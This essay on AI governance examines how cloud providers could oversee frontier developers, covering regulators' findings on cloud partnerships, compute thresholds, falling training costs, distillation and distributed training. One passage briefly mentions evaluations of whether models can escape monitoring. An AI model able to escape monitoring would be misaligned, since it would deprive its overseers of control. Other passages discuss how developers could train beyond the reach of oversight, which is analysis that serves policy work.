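Google and Meta have no outside provider for the machines they own. Both also rent some chips from other companies, but those companies can see only the work done on the rented chips. If Google underreported a DeepMind training run, nobody could detect it from suppliers' invoices. Even the number of chips is harder to check at Google than at Meta, because Google designs most of its own.

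### What American and British authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received large shareholdings and rights to part of the developers' revenue. Some also had a say in certain decisions, or a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of each investment on the investor's own cloud, so part of the money returned to the investor as sales. The staff warned that the deals might make it harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, and for the developers to change providers. They also found that the investors could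 get sensitive technical and business information that others could not, which supports the worry in Anthropic's filing.

The report was a study that did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, and it led to no order to change the partnerships. Some terms have since loosened for commercial reasons. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

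In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the partnerships counted as mergers. It dropped its reviews of Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google in autumn 2024, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify and Google had not gained material influence. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not since gained control, so there was no merger to investigate. These decisions only settled a question of merger law, and a shareholder can have a strong reason to overlook a problem without controlling the company.

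The CMA's separate inquiry into cloud services ended on 31 July 2025. It covered the whole market, from small businesses to government departments, and found that Amazon and Microsoft each received roughly 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on rented infrastructure. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year, which the inquiry attributed to technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage.

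The inquiry group recommended, rather than imposing remedies, that the CMA consider early in 2026 whether to investigate if Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status". This legal label lets the CMA write binding rules of conduct for a company. The rules would cover fair competition and would not require either company to monitor AI training.

### Fewer providers or more?

Seven companies owned most of the chips that the largest Western developers used at the end of 2025. A regulator could agree with seven companies on what to record and how to report it. With 70, it would need many more inspectors and a way to combine records when a developer split its work among providers. But competition authorities would prefer more providers, because customers would then pay less and be able to switch.

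The CMA's concern about switching shows that promoting competition can conflict directly with overseeing AI developers. High transfer fees and incompatible systems make it hard for customers to leave a cloud provider. This is bad for prices but useful to an authority that wants a suspicious developer to stay where it can be monitored. In the EU, the Data Act bans charges for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027. The ban would also benefit a developer that had just lost its account.

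Competition rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers probably have little effect on frontier developers. Transfer fees matter little to a company that spends billions on computing, and Anthropic has already spent years on software that assigns its work to different chips and clouds. Governments could also make switching less useful for evading oversight by imposing the same duties on every large provider. Competition policy conflicts most with oversight when a regulator relies on customers being unable to switch.

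Another danger is that officials who depend on a few companies may start to protect them politically. In 1981, the US Justice Department was suing to break up AT&T, the telephone monopoly, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. The department continued, and AT&T agreed the next year to give up its local telephone companies. Security officials do not always succeed in protecting such companies, but an agency that used Amazon and Microsoft to watch AI developers might well make a similar argument.

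### Would regulation entrench the largest firms?

The cost of checking customers could burden small cloud providers more than large ones. Suppose a provider needs $5 million a year for the staff and software. Microsoft would earn that from OpenAI in about an hour, but a small cloud company with sales of $50 million would spend a tenth of its revenue.

Privacy law provides some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. A week after it did, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most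 closely. Cautious customers may react to cloud rules in the same way and choose a provider they expect regulators to trust.

The counterargument is that the big cloud companies already have this power and use it with few public duties. They can decide whom to serve and can see much of what their rivals are doing. A law could require them to report according to fixed criteria, forbid them to use the information commercially, and let customers appeal. It could apply only to very large clusters, which a cloud company with $50 million in sales could not afford to build.

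The second argument seems stronger for a narrow rule, and the first for a broad one. Even a narrow rule might discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, though a provider about to rent out 50,000 chips can probably afford a compliance department. A more serious risk would arise if the law let providers decide which developers were trustworthy, because Google could then turn away a start-up and cite safety as the reason. This objection resembles the charge of regulatory capture against pacing laws, but here the company would apply the rule as well as help to shape it.

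### Equal duties and outside auditors

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers have the same duties for in-house computing as for customers' computing, so Google would have to report DeepMind's training runs as well as Anthropic's. But someone outside Google would have to check what it reported about itself. An auditor could compare purchases from Nvidia or Broadcom with the chips installed, compare the installed chips with total chip-hours, and then examine a sample of jobs. The audit would also establish how many of Google's chips DeepMind uses, which outsiders can now only guess.

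On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord and that it sets no penalties.

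In December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls in place. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord covers Google, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the six companies agreed to it, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

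It makes sense to start with Google, Meta and SpaceX, because each trains models on its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic will also have auditors, but no one has promised an outside check on what Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle record about their customers. The published deadlines concern model safety, not computing records.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. AI auditors have no comparable supervisor. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company, which would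 remove the auditor's most obvious reason to please the company.

### Separation and public computing

A more drastic remedy would keep cloud companies out of the AI model business. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that also mined coal could favour its own mines. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make a similar case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They would separate layers of the industry, require companies that control essential inputs to serve customers on equal terms, and have the government offer a public alternative.

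If Google had to split its cloud business from DeepMind, DeepMind would have to buy computing power from an outside provider, and Anthropic's supplier would no longer compete with it. The new cloud company could still own shares in developers, so the law would have to limit those shareholdings too. Separation would also be expensive for DeepMind, which gets its chips at cost, and hard to apply to Meta, whose data centres mostly serve its own apps. Even without separation, a duty to serve all customers equally could be useful because it would stop a provider from refusing a competitor on a pretext, as long as the law still allowed refusals on specific safety grounds.

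The American government has shown little interest in forcing companies to sell their stakes in AI developers. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its shares in Anthropic. It dropped that request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments.

Public computing would do less about the conflict of interest, because developers would still rent most of their chips from companies. But a regulator with its own cluster could re-run parts of a training run without asking Amazon for machines, and it would employ engineers who know what a provider's records should look like. The planned Solstice machine would be big enough for this work, though even that project relies on Oracle.

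## What weakens the leverage?

Governing AI through cloud providers works best if dangerous models need a lot of compute in a few places. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and anyone who copies a finished model can skip most or all of the training.

### Falling training costs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked this trend in image recognition. By 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, with 44 times fewer operations. Over the same period, chips improving at their usual rate would have given an 11-fold gain.

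For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute as follows:

capability = k × log(training operations) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

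If that rate continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will soon take far fewer. The table assumes a 29-day run on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and October 2026 rental prices.

| | Operations | Chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 100,000 | $190 million |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | $32 million |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | $5 million |

Many companies can supply 2,800 linked chips, though few can supply 100,000. In two years, a Chinese company could do the same work in about three and a half months using only the 760 or so H100s that a foreign data centre is allowed to rent to it without an American licence.

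The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families give central estimates of four-, five- and 20-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at one- to 50-fold. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones.

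Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. If the compute needed halved each year, the run in the table would still cost around $48 million after two years.

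This gives a regulator limited comfort. A run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations is hundreds of thousands of times larger than those Patel and Han tested, so a developer training at that scale would probably get most of the benefit of the newer methods. Leading developers also use these methods, and can build a better model with the same 10^26 operations. The best models may therefore keep needing large clusters while matching last year's abilities takes less and less compute.

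### The debate over thresholds

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models therefore appear to fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high.

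backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. It notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving them out. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to 10^26. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would only just catch someone who built an equivalent model today, and would probably miss someone who did it a year later.

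The size of the main training run has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. After pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Small gaps mean little because the tests used different settings, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to dismiss.

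Critics of thresholds have long argued that training compute is a poor measure of danger and that any number written into law will go out of date. The usual defence is that a threshold need only be a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a regulator can estimate compute before a model exists and measure it cheaply, then use tests of the model to decide which duties should apply. Kaplan's figures count strongly against setting the filter at 10^26, but less against having a filter at all.

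Lowering the threshold would bring in more companies. In October, David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. His estimate now looks far too high for most of Anthropic's models. Still, the word "eventually" seems fair, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

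The $1 billion spending test in California's SB 27 protects start-ups, but it would also exempt an unknown company that built one dangerous model cheaply.

The right threshold depends on its purpose. If officials want to watch only the most advanced developers, they will probably have to raise it as those developers' training runs grow. Covering every model as capable as today's best would instead require them to divide it by about six each year.

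Some developers would rather measure the models. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A company would cross each limit only after it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning and, according to Radar Digital, warned that developers might respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models, checks on whether they can escape monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

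A cloud provider cannot determine any of these from a bill or a power meter. Rules based on them would have to rely on evaluators inside the developer, with the provider in a supporting role. California may be moving in that direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage, and a state power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

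### Experiments and inference

A training run of 10^26 operations would use only half a per cent of the operations that the chips OpenAI had in December 2025 could perform in a year. Serving customers and doing research each use much of the rest. Companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Each experiment can be far below a reporting threshold even if the experiments together use more compute than the final run.

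Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a limit on total research compute could work better than a limit on single runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to estimate the effect. He uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on labour, human or AI, and on the compute available for research:

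progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a law cut a company's research compute to a quarter of its current level, roughly the initial effect of Dean and Larsen's proposed 15 per cent cap. If labour stayed the same, progress would slow by a little less than half, since 0.25^0.45 is about 0.54.

The formula is a simplification, and the evidence behind it is hard to check. Tadepalli was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the independent research group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic probably gave its researchers. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the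 evidence that METR found most informative.

Some of the newer proposals do count research. SB 27's cap would cover training, experiments and AI agents that work on research, according to Lifland and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the measurements the company has started to publish of how it allocates its compute.

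Inference is harder to fit into such rules. Cloud companies run some models as part of their own business, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that counting this inference would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute, and a cap would have to specify which company's total it belonged to. Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that demand for inference tokens is rising about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them rises three- to fourfold. Models can often solve harder problems when they get more compute during inference, so a customer may obtain abilities beyond what the size of the training run would suggest.

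Providers also keep some lasting influence, because running a model as a workforce of thousands of agents takes a large cluster, and the cluster's owner can refuse to run them.

### Training in more places

As the number of chips needed for a given training run falls, more chip owners can host it. Chinese companies hold 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is ten times what a one-month run of 10^26 operations requires. American officials have little influence over those chips. A law can more easily cover smaller clouds and developers' own data centres, though the regulator would have more companies to inspect.

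A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Such runs use very fast links between a few large sites, whose owners still have records of nearly everything. Training over the ordinary internet would be harder to oversee, because many owners might each hold a small part of the record.

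The main obstacle to training a model across distant sites is the time they take to exchange results. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, a full-sized training step took about six seconds. Sending the whole model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 11 minutes, so sites that pooled their results after every step would be idle 99 per cent of the time.

DiLoCo, a method developed by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, gets around this by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in this example would train for 49 minutes and then wait for 11, which is tolerable. But copies that train separately for long periods may learn less from each operation, and public tests have been much smaller than frontier runs.

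INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained across several countries in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, from 2026, is one of the largest models trained over the internet that developers have documented. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

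That is about a two-hundredth of 10^26, so training over the internet is not yet a practical way to build a frontier model. However, it is about a sixth of the 2.8 × 10^24 operations that, in two years, might be enough to match a model trained today with 10^26. Dispersed training could therefore reproduce older capabilities well before it can produce new ones. Providers that each see only part of a run would then have to compare records.

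### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated it in a January 2025 paper on its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce 800,000 worked examples, then trained smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, solved only 47 per cent.

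The smaller model did better when it learned from a stronger model than when it learned by trial and error, and the training took much less compute. It still needed a compute-intensive pretraining run first. Models trained this way also tend to perform worse than the models they learn from, as this one did.

DeepSeek distilled its own model, but a developer can also distill a competitor's, usually in violation of the competitor's terms. Cloud providers can do little to prevent this. The provider hosting the student model sees a modest training job, and the one hosting the teacher model sees a customer sending many queries. The teacher model's developer is in the best position to notice unusual usage and close the account.

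The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so nobody has to imitate it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The average gap on Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, can be longer or shorter than an overall index suggests.

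Developers still have to train each open-weight model, usually on a large cluster. A government with authority over that cluster could set conditions before the model is published, but it cannot recall copies afterward.

### A more concentrated frontier

Leading developers are using a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its "naïve illustration", they would use about 80 per cent within five years if they kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world's stock tripled.

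This is unlikely to happen on schedule. Once the largest developers use most of the compute, their use can grow only about as fast as the industry's total, and Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year. Spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so growth would have to slow unless AI greatly sped up the economy. A move towards 80 per cent is more believable than reaching it, because both companies' revenue has been growing very quickly.

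If frontier AI development becomes more concentrated, it will be easier to monitor. A regulator could follow most of the leading research by obtaining good records from the suppliers of a few developers. It would also have more leverage over those developers, since a company that relies on millions of chips can't easily replace them.

The same projection does not show how to contain a capability that has become cheap. If the world's stock of compute triples every year for five years, it grows 243-fold. Even if two developers take more than 80 per cent of that, everyone else will have nearly 50 times as much compute as at the start. Better training methods would also make each chip more useful.

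Cloud providers could therefore give a government early warning of a new capability and some power to delay it, but they could not permanently keep it from spreading. How long a delay lasts depends on how the capability spreads. Under the sixfold estimate, the cost of a $190 million training run would fall to $5 million in two years. If another developer publishes a comparable model, the delay may be only about four months.
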